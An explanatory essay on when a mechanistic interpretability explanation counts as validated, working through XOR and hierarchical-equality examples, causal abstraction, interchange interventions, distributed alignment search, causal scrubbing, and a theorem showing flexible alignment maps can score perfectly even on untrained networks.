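# When a mechanistic explanation of a neural network counts as validated

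## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what validating it means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does some task well. Nobody writes down the steps by which it does the task, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover them from the trained network. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which algorithm the network runs and where in the network each step happens. Researchers have proposed such explanations for toy networks that compute a single logical function and for parts of large language models. They usually support an explanation by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is right. However, several incompatible explanations can pass the same experiment, and the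 field has no agreed standard for deciding when one of them has enough evidence to count as validated.

### Activations, layers, heads and interventions

A network computes in stages called layers, each containing many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights are fixed after training, but activations depend on the input, so they are a complete record of what the network computed on a given input. A network made up only of such layers is a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

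Most large language models use another design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each token. Some parts of each layer work on one token's list at a time. Attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the given token's list. For example, a head might carry information about a name from early in a sentence to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

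An intervention sets some of these activations to a chosen value partway through a run and lets the rest of the computation continue. The value can be zero, an average, or the value the same activations had when the network ran on a different input.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that experimenters can read every activation in a neural network exactly, repeat every run perfectly and intervene anywhere, but still do not understand the system. No physiologist has this kind of access to a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use David Marr's three levels of analysis to identify what is missing. Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches the goal, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. Researchers know a neural network's implementation completely (it is a long series of matrix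 multiplications), but they don't know its algorithm.

Experiments on validating explanations often use a language task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Researchers commonly score the model by how much higher it rates "Mary" than "John" as the next word. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that is very small by current standards. Later researchers have often used the same case to try out their own tests of explanations.

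### An algorithm and a mapping

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanistic explanation as both an algorithm and an account of where the algorithm sits in the network. That account consists of a circuit and a mapping. The circuit is the part of the network's computational graph that supposedly produces the behaviour. The mapping is a function that takes the activations of a group of neurons and returns the value of one variable in the algorithm.

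Their illustration is a vision system that recognises rectangles. The algorithm might detect edges, then detect right angles, and report a rectangle if it finds four. To turn this into an explanation of a particular network, a researcher has to specify which neurons carry the result "right angle here" and which of their activations count as "yes". This mapping is meant to discard detail, since many different activations count as the same "yes".

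A much smaller example, exclusive-or (XOR), is more useful here. XOR takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There is more than one way to compute it.

- Algorithm A computes p = x OR y and q = x AND y, and then returns p AND NOT q. (At least one of the inputs is on, but not both.)
- Algorithm B computes r = x AND NOT y and s = y AND NOT x, and then returns r OR s. (Only x is on, or only y is.)

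| x | y | p | q | Output of A | r | s | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns are the same, but the intermediate columns differ in more than their labels. Halfway through algorithm A, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have become indistinguishable, because both give p = 1 and q = 0. At the same point, algorithm B still distinguishes those two inputs but has merged (0, 0) with (1, 1), which algorithm A keeps apart.

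A small MLP can run either algorithm with the same wiring, depending on its weights and thresholds. Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, two middle neurons and one output neuron, where each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If both middle neurons have weights of 1 on x and 1 on y, with a threshold of 0.5 for neuron 1 and 1.5 for neuron 2, then neuron 1 computes p and neuron 2 computes q. An output neuron with weights 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5 then computes p AND NOT q. If the weights are instead 1 and −1 for neuron 1, −1 and 1 for neuron 2, and 1 and 1 for the output neuron, with every threshold at 0.5, then neuron 1 computes r, neuron 2 computes s, and the output neuron computes r OR s.

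These two networks give the same output on all four possible inputs, so even exhaustive behavioural testing cannot show which algorithm each one uses. Trained networks can have many more than two candidate explanations. In one small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues counted tens of thousands that met the usual criteria.

### Four properties of an explanation

Suppose a researcher receives the network that runs algorithm B without knowing how its weights were chosen. Her explanation of the network can have or lack each of four properties.

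An explanation can *reproduce the behaviour*. Algorithm A does this perfectly, and so would a table with four entries. This property is easy to achieve and does not depend on the mapping.

An explanation can be *consistent with the causal data*, the records of how the output changed under interventions. Suppose a researcher believes that the network runs algorithm A, with q in neuron 1 and p in neuron 2. She runs the network on (1, 0) and records the activation of neuron 1, then runs the network on (1, 1) and replaces neuron 1's activation with the recorded one. If neuron 1 carried q, this would change q from 1 to 0, and p AND NOT q would be 1. The output is 1, as she predicted. But neuron 1 actually carries r, so she has changed r from 0 to 1, which makes r OR s equal to 1 as well. There are twelve ways to transplant neuron 1's activation from one input into a run on a different input, and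 in six of them the wrong explanation and the right one predict the same output. A researcher who happened to run only those six would find that every result matched her false explanation.

A mechanistic explanation can be *validated*, which here means that it has passed tests that rival explanations would probably have failed, within a stated scope and under stated assumptions. The other six transplants are tests of this kind. One of them puts the activation of neuron 1 from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1). The output should be 1 if neuron 1 carries q and 0 if it carries r, and the network outputs 0. Algorithm B with r in neuron 1 passes all six tests, while this version of algorithm A does not. The scope is these four inputs and this one neuron, and the tests rule out only this one rival. One assumption is that the transplants do not make the network compute in a way it never does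 in normal operation. This definition is only a working one, because proposals in the literature differ on nearly every part of it, including how many rivals must be ruled out and which assumptions need their own check.

Finally, an explanation can be *true*. The explanation that this network runs algorithm B is true because the weights make neuron 1 compute r and neuron 2 compute s, and it would be true even if nobody had ever run an experiment. A lucky guess can therefore be true without being validated. An explanation may also pass demanding tests and still be false, because nobody thought of the correct alternative.

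This example is somewhat artificial because the network has only two middle neurons, so the researcher could just look at when each one is active. Neuron 1 is active only on (1, 0), which fits r but not q. In a language model, one variable of the algorithm may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may take part in several variables. Researchers can therefore rarely identify variables by inspection, and they rely mostly on interventions.

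Writers in the field often use the single word "faithful" for both the first and the last of the four properties. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate them. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it assigns at each layer closely match the model's actual activations there. Algorithm A is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the researcher's network. The definition of explanatory faithfulness is a good account of what it would take for an explanation to be true, and it sensibly makes faithfulness a matter of degree and relative to a set of inputs. It does not by itself provide a test, because "closely match" presupposes a mapping between the explanation's values and the activations, and that mapping is part of what is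 in dispute.

### How-possibly and how-actually

Philosophers of biology and neuroscience worked on this problem long before it arose for trained networks. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change from starting conditions to an end state. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, from how-actually models, which describe the parts and activities that do produce it. For example, two sticks with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers correctly, but most people do not multiply that way. Between the two kinds are how-plausibly models, which fit what scientists already know about the parts to varying degrees.

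His main case is the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who in 1952 published equations for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The equations fitted the measurements extremely well. The term for the current of sodium ions contains the factor m³h, which can be read as the probability that three particles have moved into place in the cell membrane (each with probability m) and that a fourth particle, which could block the current, is absent (with probability h). Hodgkin and Huxley had roughly this picture in mind. But they had used two variables there because two were easier to fit to the curves than one, and they knew that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the cell's behaviour just as well. They therefore refused to take the fit as support for the picture, writing that "the success of the equations is no evidence in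 favour of the mechanism".

The fit was already excellent, so further support had to come from studying the parts themselves. Over the following decades other researchers isolated the proteins that let the ions through, sequenced them, altered them by mutation, blocked them with drugs and recorded from them one at a time. From this history Craver draws a preliminary list of marks that distinguish a real part from a useful fiction. Researchers can detect a real part by several independent techniques and use it to change other things. It exists under the conditions that the explanation is about, not only in a contrived laboratory state, and it makes a difference to the phenomenon. Craver adds that two how-possibly mechanisms can account equally well for what a cell does in normal conditions but predict different results when someone blocks, modifies or otherwise disturbs the mechanism. This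 applies directly to neural networks. Normal operation of the XOR network could not separate algorithm A from algorithm B, but some of the disturbances could.

Philosophers use "how-actually" in different senses. Craver requires that the model correctly describe the mechanism, which means it must be true. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, treats the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually models as a matter of evidence. On his account, testing can turn a how-possibly model into a how-actually model without any change to the model itself, and the more support it gains, the further it moves along the scale. This is close to being validated. Both uses are reasonable, but a well-tested false explanation could count as how-actually in Povich's sense and not in Craver's.

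### The demand for a mapping

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, made this a requirement. A mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between its variables plausibly correspond to causal relations between the components. For algorithm A, this would mean that something in the network carries p, something carries q, and these two things cause the output in the way that "p AND NOT q" describes.

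The requirement has met considerable resistance. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, objects to the thesis that all explanation in neuroscience must be mechanistic. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, reviews several other critics, including Mazviita Chirimuuta. She reads the requirement as a commitment to "more detail is better" and answers that some models explain by leaving the mechanism out. Such a model can show, for instance, why a certain computation is an efficient way to code a signal, whatever circuit carries it out. Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had meant *relevant* detail, and that an abstract model can still describe a mechanism.

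Most of this quarrel doesn't need to be settled for neural networks. An efficiency argument about a network may well be a good explanation of something, but it is not a claim about where the steps happen. Anyone who offers a mechanistic explanation is making such a claim, and so has accepted the demand for a mapping. That demand is compatible with abstraction, since a mapping that sends many activations to one value is itself an abstraction. It is harder to decide how much of the algorithm has to map. In his single-author 2011 paper, Kaplan required only that at least one variable or dependency correspond to something in the mechanism. By that weak standard, a researcher who located q but never found p would still have explained something.

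Kaplan and Craver's word "plausible" also leaves open which further evidence takes an explanation from consistent to validated. The researcher who assigned q to neuron 1 had a mapping that was consistent with everything she had measured, including six interventions. But the network worked differently, so hers was only a how-possibly explanation. Six more transplants were enough in her case because there were only two candidate explanations and she could have listed both, whereas nobody can list all the candidates for a language model.

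## What agreement under intervention shows

For each transplant on the XOR network, the researcher compared the network's output with her algorithm's prediction. Causal abstraction generalizes this comparison. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, under a given mapping, if the two respond the same way to every matched pair of interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory for neural networks and expresses many of the field's experimental methods in its terms.

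### Two causal models and a map between them

The theory treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

The usual test case is the hierarchical equality task, (x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4). The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists use versions of this task to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, L and R. L is true if x1 and x2 are equal, R is true if x3 and x4 are equal, and the output is true if L and R have the same value.

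The very small network below, adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), can run this algorithm. Its inputs are 0 or 1, and max(0, n) means n if n is positive and 0 otherwise.

- First layer: h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)
- Second layer: m1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), m2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), m3 = h1 + h2, m4 = h3 + h4
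- Output: o = max(0, m1 + m2 − 0.99 × m3 − 0.99 × m4)

The sum h1 + h2 is 0 if x1 and x2 are equal and 1 if they differ, and h3 + h4 does the same for the right pair. The later neurons compare the two sums. The output o is 0 if the sums are equal, which counts as "true", and 0.01 if they are not, which counts as "false".

The mapping assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no overlaps. L gets h1 and h2, which translate to true if they are equal and false otherwise. R gets h3 and h4 with the same rule, and the output variable gets o. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, so the explanation leaves it out. Together these translations make up the alignment map, which turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm.

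### One activation swap

The standard intervention is the transplant used in the XOR example. Researchers call it an interchange intervention or an activation patch. It copies activations from the network's run on one input, the source, into its run on another, the base. For example, suppose the base is (1, 1, 1, 0), where the left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so the answer is false. The source is (0, 1, 1, 1), where the left pair is unequal. The intervention replaces h1 and h2 in the base run with their values from the source run, and the network computes everything after that as usual.

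| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | m1, m2, m3, m4 | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | false |
| Source (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Base with h1, h2 from the source | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | true |

In the algorithm, the matching intervention sets L to false and leaves R at its base value, which is also false. L and R are now the same, so the algorithm returns true, and so does the network. The choice of source makes this a fairly demanding test, because the network's answer was false on both the base and the source, so the new answer cannot be a copy of either. It comes from combining "left pair unequal" from one input with "right pair unequal" from the other, as the algorithm requires.

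There are two ways to arrive at the algorithm's final state. One is to intervene on the network, let it finish and translate the result with the alignment map. The other is to translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. Causal abstraction requires that both routes end in the same place. If τ is the alignment map, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, then for every i that has a match

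τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i).

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) call this consistency equation the fundamental rule of abstraction and show that several definitions in the literature are versions of it.

The words "that has a match" restrict the requirement. In this network no input makes h1 and h2 both equal to 1, because x1 cannot be both larger and smaller than x2. The alignment map therefore needs no value for that state, and swapping in both neurons' values from an ordinary run never produces it. An explanation that passes every swap has passed only for activations that some input produces. It may not predict what the network would do if a researcher set h1 to 0.3 or to 50. This limit may not matter to someone who wants to explain normal operation, but it should matter to someone who plans to steer the network by writing in new activations.

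### Scoring many swaps

A single matching swap is weak evidence, so researchers run many. Geiger and colleagues built a larger network by hand for the same task, with three shapes as the possible objects. It has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 pairings of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations when L and R each come from a separate source. They checked by computer that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, as expected, because they had built the network to agree. Nobody can run every swap on a language model, so researchers take a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If every base is paired with itself as the source, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

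The small network shows how to read such a score. It has 16 inputs, so there are 256 ways to pair a base with a source. With L assigned to h1 and h2, all 256 swaps give the predicted output, and IIA is 100%. If a researcher instead assigns L to two neurons that have no effect on the output, IIA is still 50%, because L has the same value on both inputs in half of the pairs, and for those the algorithm correctly predicts no change.

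A partly right mapping does better than that. If she assigns L to h1 alone, 176 of the 256 swaps come out as predicted, an IIA of 69%. All 80 failures involve a left pair of (0, 1), the one case that h2 registers and h1 does not. The average does not show that the explanation is reliable for some inputs and systematically wrong for others. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction allows separate choices of how to measure the disagreement on one intervention, which interventions to sample and how often, and how to combine the results. They mention that other researchers have used the largest disagreement instead of an average. The worst case, which IIA does not measure, is often more relevant to a safety claim.

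A high IIA rules out the possibility that the chosen neurons are irrelevant to the behaviour. It also rules out rival algorithms that predict different outputs on enough of the sampled swaps, sometimes including a rival that is only slightly different, as with h1.

But IIA compares only outputs, whereas the consistency equation compares every variable of the algorithm, so a false claim can get a perfect IIA. Suppose the researcher claims that h1 and h2 carry the actual values of x1 and x2, and that a later step works out whether they are equal. Copying h1 and h2 from a source should then make the network answer as if it had received the source's left pair. All 256 swaps give the output she predicts, so her IIA is 100%. Yet the claim is false, because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce h1 = h2 = 0, and nothing computed from h1 and h2 could distinguish them. The claim fails under the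 full definition because, as Geiger and colleagues note, if two inputs give the same activations but different values of the variable, no alignment map exists for that assignment and the abstraction fails.

Even the full consistency equation describes only how whole models respond to interventions. Lorenz and Tull distinguish it from a stronger relation in which each rule of the algorithm also corresponds to a specific component of the network, and they leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy this stronger relation. Researchers have since proposed requirements for the internal steps.

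### Learning the map by gradient descent

In the examples so far, each variable had its own neurons, which is rare in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues give a simple illustration with two neurons that store two inputs, x1 and x2, on axes tilted by 20 degrees. The first neuron holds about 0.94 × x1 + 0.34 × x2, and the second holds about −0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2. Each neuron mixes the two inputs, so swapping either neuron's value would disturb both. But 0.94 times the first neuron minus 0.34 times the second gives x1, so rotating the axes by 20 degrees makes it possible to swap x1 alone.

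Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. It starts from a proposed algorithm and a chosen layer of the network, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

1. Decide how many of the rotated coordinates each variable will get. This number stays fixed.
2. Draw a base input and one or more source inputs, and run the algorithm with the matching intervention to find the output it predicts.
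3. Run the network on the same inputs and rotate the layer's activations. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the source, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compute a loss, which is large when the network gives low probability to the algorithm's output.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly in the direction that reduces the loss (this is gradient descent, the method that also trains networks), and repeat with new inputs.

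The network's weights do not change. The researcher then computes IIA on swaps that the search did not use, to guard against a rotation that merely fits the training examples.

Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, in a network trained on hierarchical equality, no sets of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but DAS found a rotation of a hidden layer that revealed them. Sutter and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on a three-layer MLP that solved the task more than 99% of the time, and they tested three algorithms. One computes both L and R, one computes only L and finishes in a single further step, and one copies x1 and computes the answer directly from there. With rotations, the scores for the first two algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer, while the score for the algorithm that copies x1 stayed around 50%. So the results of a rotation-based test can differ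 between layers and between algorithms, and an algorithm that a researcher proposes can fail it.

When several algorithms score well, the network need not be running exactly one of them. The algorithm with only L is the algorithm with L and R, with R left out of the description, so both can be correct. A pass for the shorter one doesn't show how the network handles the right pair. A low score may mean that the variable isn't there, that it is there in a form no rotation can isolate, or that the search got stuck.

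A pass has a similar weakness. DAS trains the map to make the swaps work, using only the outputs. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers then take a low loss as sufficient evidence for the abstraction and hardly check how the map produces it. A flexible enough map can fit almost anything, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much freedom the search has. Geiger, Harding and Icard raise the possibility that the variable exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. A researcher who located L with pictures of shapes might find, when she switches to pictures of arrows, that her coordinates don't carry sameness in general. Held-out swaps drawn from the same set of inputs cannot reveal this.

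### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually change a variable and check that the output changes to match. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead makes all the changes that should not matter if the hypothesis is right and then measures how much performance the network loses.

The hypothesis is again an algorithm plus an assignment of network parts to variables. Geiger and colleagues describe the procedure as recursive. It works back from the output towards the input, replacing the value that arrives through each connection. Each replacement comes from a run on a random input. Any input can be used for a connection that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, but for a connection it includes, the input must give the variable in question the same value as the original input does.

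For the base input (1, 1, 1, 0), L is true and R is false. The procedure may take h1 and h2 from any input whose left pair is equal, such as (0, 0, 0, 0), and h3 and h4 from any input whose right pair is unequal, such as (1, 0, 0, 1). These replacements change h3 from 1 to 0 and h4 from 0 to 1. The output remains 0.01, so the answer is still false. Every other permitted replacement also leaves the answer unchanged, so the network keeps its perfect accuracy.

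The hypothesis that h1 alone carries L does worse. It treats h2 as irrelevant, so h2 takes its value from any input, while h1 takes its value from an input with the right value of L. If the rest of the hypothesis is correct, accuracy falls from 100% to 69%. The hypothesis also has an IIA of 69%, but this is a coincidence. The drop in accuracy shows that the network was using something the hypothesis left out. The main strength of the method is that the researcher does not have to guess which omitted part might be important, because the procedure scrambles all of them at once.

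Agreement under intervention is much less effective at catching a hypothesis that includes too much. For example, the false claim that h1 and h2 carry the exact values of x1 and x2 permits replacements only from inputs with an identical left pair, and such inputs produce identical values of h1 and h2. Those replacements change nothing, so they cannot lower performance, even though the neurons lack some of the information the claim attributes to them. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every activation carries the entire input would allow no real changes and would pass on any network.

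Geiger and colleagues add that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm and uses it only to decide which inputs count as interchangeable. It therefore does not test what happens when L goes from true to false, as the swap from (0, 1, 1, 1) did. The two tests complement each other fairly well, because scrubbing tests for dependencies that the explanation rules out, and interchange interventions test for the effects that it predicts.

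### Scores for circuits

Many studies make a more modest claim about which parts of the network produce a behaviour, without fully committing to what each part computes. The usual test is ablation, which is similar to a lesion study in neuroscience. The researcher disables everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. To disable a part, the researcher can set its activations to zero, replace them with an average over many inputs, add random noise or substitute activations from another input. The result may depend on which method is used.

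Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for indirect object identification this way, using averages as the replacement values. Their study is now mainly of historical interest as an account of a language model, but its criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality are still useful. Roughly, a circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything else is disabled, complete if it contains all the parts the network uses for that behaviour, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts.

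The need for more than one score is clearest when a network has a backup component, because a single score would hide the conflict between completeness and minimality. Suppose attention heads A and B both carry the correct name to the last position, and either one is enough to get the answer right. A researcher who finds only head A has a circuit that is faithful, because the behaviour survives without B, and minimal, because it has no superfluous parts. But the circuit isn't complete, because disabling head A breaks it while the full network still works using head B. Adding B makes the circuit complete, but either head can then be removed without loss, so the circuit fails a simple test of minimality.

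A circuit that scores high on faithfulness, completeness and minimality is not missing anything essential, has no unnecessary parts, and does not owe its success to parts that the researcher left running. But these scores do not establish which algorithm the circuit runs. In the XOR network from the previous section, the circuit made up of both middle neurons and their connections is faithful, complete and minimal whether the weights implement algorithm A or algorithm B. Geiger and colleagues make the same point formally. They describe a circuit test as a comparison between the network and an algorithm with only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the rest of the network is disabled. This comparison leaves out any algorithm that the circuit might be running. Faithfulness as a circuit score is therefore much weaker than explanatory faithfulness in Ayonrinde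 and Jaburi's sense, which also requires the intermediate values to match.

### The advance over probing

All these tests leave some questions open, but far fewer than earlier methods did. The most popular of those methods was probing, in which a researcher trains a separate, usually simple model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether x1 and x2 are equal, then the layer contains that information.

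But the network may never use it. Suppose someone adds a third middle neuron to the XOR network that copies x but connects to the output with a weight of zero. A probe on this neuron predicts x perfectly, but swapping the neuron's activation between inputs never changes the output. The swap shows that the network doesn't use this copy of x, even though the probe can read it. Geiger and colleagues cite several studies to support the general conclusion that successful probing does not guarantee a causal role.

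Geiger, Harding and Icard explain the difference using three conditions that part of a system must meet to represent a property during a task. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Probing tests only the first condition. An interchange intervention tests the second directly, and it can also deliberately cause misrepresentation. In the swap on the base (1, 1, 1, 0), the left pair was equal, but h1 and h2 held the values that normally go with an unequal pair, and the network gave the answer that would be right if the pair had been unequal. That result is hard to explain if h1 and h2 only correlate with L.

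Causal tests also improve on methods based on behaviour alone. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs near a given one. It gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour, so it cannot distinguish the two XOR networks, although a single well-chosen transplant can.

This is a good defence of causal tests, and none of the later criticism overturns it. It supports the specific claim that these activations make this difference to the output on these inputs. Concluding that the network runs this algorithm requires more, and the history of probing gives reason for caution. Researchers argued for years about how complex a probe could be before its success reflected what the probe had learned rather than what the network had learned. Sutter and colleagues argue that the alignment map now raises the same problem, and that the debate about probes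 never settled it.

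## How a wrong explanation can pass causal tests

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, a researcher who may use any alignment map can match any neural network to any algorithm that solves the same task. Every activation swap will then produce the output the algorithm predicts, so a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would not be evidence of how the network works. Most researchers restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions, but wrong explanations can pass under linear maps too, for a different reason.

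### The triviality theorem

Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally rotates a layer's activations before each swap and rotates them back afterwards. The theorem allows any reversible function, however complicated, in place of the rotation, and the function can differ between layers. The swapped values must still come from running the network on real inputs.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

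1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, later steps can sit in later layers, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
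5. The network solves the task.

The algorithm must also solve the task, so "any algorithm" means any algorithm with the right outputs. This requirement doesn't exclude any of the rival algorithms that matter here, because algorithms A and B for exclusive-or (XOR) have identical outputs and differ only in their intermediate steps.

### How the construction works

For example, suppose the XOR network that runs algorithm B has an extra layer in front, with two neurons that copy x and y. Algorithm B computes r = x AND NOT y and s = y AND NOT x, then returns r OR s. A researcher claims that the extra layer carries q = x AND y, and that the rest of the network computes (x OR y) AND NOT q. Her claim is false because the network never computes q.

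She can still build an alignment map that makes the claim pass. She numbers the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and maps the activations for input number k to the coordinates (k, k), so either coordinate alone identifies the input. She assigns the first coordinate to q and reads q as 1 when that coordinate is 4.

Suppose the base is (1, 0), which is number 3, and the source is (1, 1), which is number 4. Swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 3). No input produces these coordinates, so the researcher may map them back to any activations that are not already in use. Her algorithm predicts an output of 0, so she picks activations that make the network output 0, such as (0.01, 0).

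| Base | Source | q from source | Predicted output | Coordinates after swap | Activations she picks | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (4, 3) | (0.01, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (4, 2) | (0.02, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (4, 1) | (0.03, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (1, 4) | (1.01, 0) | 1 |

She can treat all twelve swaps between different inputs this way. The other four swaps pair an input with itself and change nothing, so her IIA is 100%. But she worked out all twelve answers herself when she built the map. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to output 0 or 1 when it gets activations that would produce that output anyway.

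The general proof does the same for networks with infinitely many inputs. The inputs are countable, so ordinary runs and swaps can produce only countably many states. But activations are real numbers, and a small change in them changes the network's output probabilities only slightly. If one state clearly gives a certain answer, so do uncountably many states around it. Uncountable infinities are larger than countable ones, so there are always unused activations for the map to use. The proof builds the maps one layer at a time. In each layer, the spare coordinate records the input and any swaps in earlier layers, so the next map can still compute the algorithm's answer.

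### How much the assumptions rule out

Text and digital images satisfy the first assumption, since anyone can list all finite strings of tokens or all images of a given size. A real computer, however, stores each activation with limited precision, so it doesn't have the uncountably many spare states that the proof uses. Wrong explanations can probably still pass the causal tests, because a layer with 512 activations of 16 bits each has 2^8192 possible states, far more than any experiment could use.

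The second assumption is the most doubtful. A neuron that computes max(0, n) outputs 0 for every negative n, so it can easily lose information. In the small hierarchical equality network from the previous section, the left pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give h1 = h2 = 0. Because no map could recover from that layer which pair the network received, the theorem doesn't apply to such a network.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if one ignores rounding, a transformer with randomly chosen weights almost surely keeps all the information about its input in every layer. The proof covers a layer's activations at all token positions together, and they only conjecture that the last position alone is enough. For trained language models, they rely on earlier work that reconstructed texts almost completely from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes to represent a text. In the multilayer perceptrons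 (MLPs) from their own experiments, they found no two inputs with the same activations. So the assumption that different inputs produce different activations is reasonable for the networks people most want to explain, but it fails for many others.

The third assumption does not fully hold for some language models, because their last layer has far fewer dimensions than their vocabulary has words, so a few words may never be the model's top prediction. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The problem hardly matters for a task with two possible answers.

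The fourth assumption excludes long algorithms. For example, ten steps that each need the result of the one before do not fit into a three-layer network. But explanations are supposed to be simpler than the network, so most that researchers propose would fit.

Sutter and colleagues defend the fifth assumption, that the network can do the task, by arguing that nobody would test an explanation of a network that can't. But their construction barely relies on this assumption. In the XOR example, the network's ability to do the task determined the outcome only when the base and the source were the same input. In every other case, the researcher determined the outcome by choosing the activations. This suggests that a flexible enough map could also align an algorithm with a network that has never learned the task, and the experiments support this.

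### Perfect scores on untrained networks

For these experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a small reversible neural network as their flexible map and trained it the way DAS trains a rotation. They compared it with rotations and with an even simpler method that assigns individual neurons to variables.

They began with the MLP trained on hierarchical equality, where scores with rotations had dropped in the third layer. A researcher might conclude from this drop that the network computes the two equalities early and has merged them by the third layer. With the flexible map, the drop disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so this conclusion depends on the choice of map.

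An untrained MLP with random weights does not compute whether two objects are equal. Yet on such a network, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of more than 80% for the algorithm that computes both equalities. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores.

The results on indirect object identification (IOI) were more extreme. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the second name is repeated, so the algorithm answers with the first name, Juana. If the variable's value is instead taken from a sentence that repeats the first name, the algorithm should answer Kristi.

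- The trained 160M and 410M models can do the task, and the flexible map aligned the algorithm with both.
- The 31M and 70M models never learn the task, but the map could align the algorithm with them as well.
- With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%.

Full training lowered the scores of the 31M and 70M models. Sutter and colleagues suspect that small models end up with activations that all point in similar directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the relevant information. Since a random network scored higher than a trained one as an implementation of the algorithm, such a score can't show whether a network has learned an algorithm.

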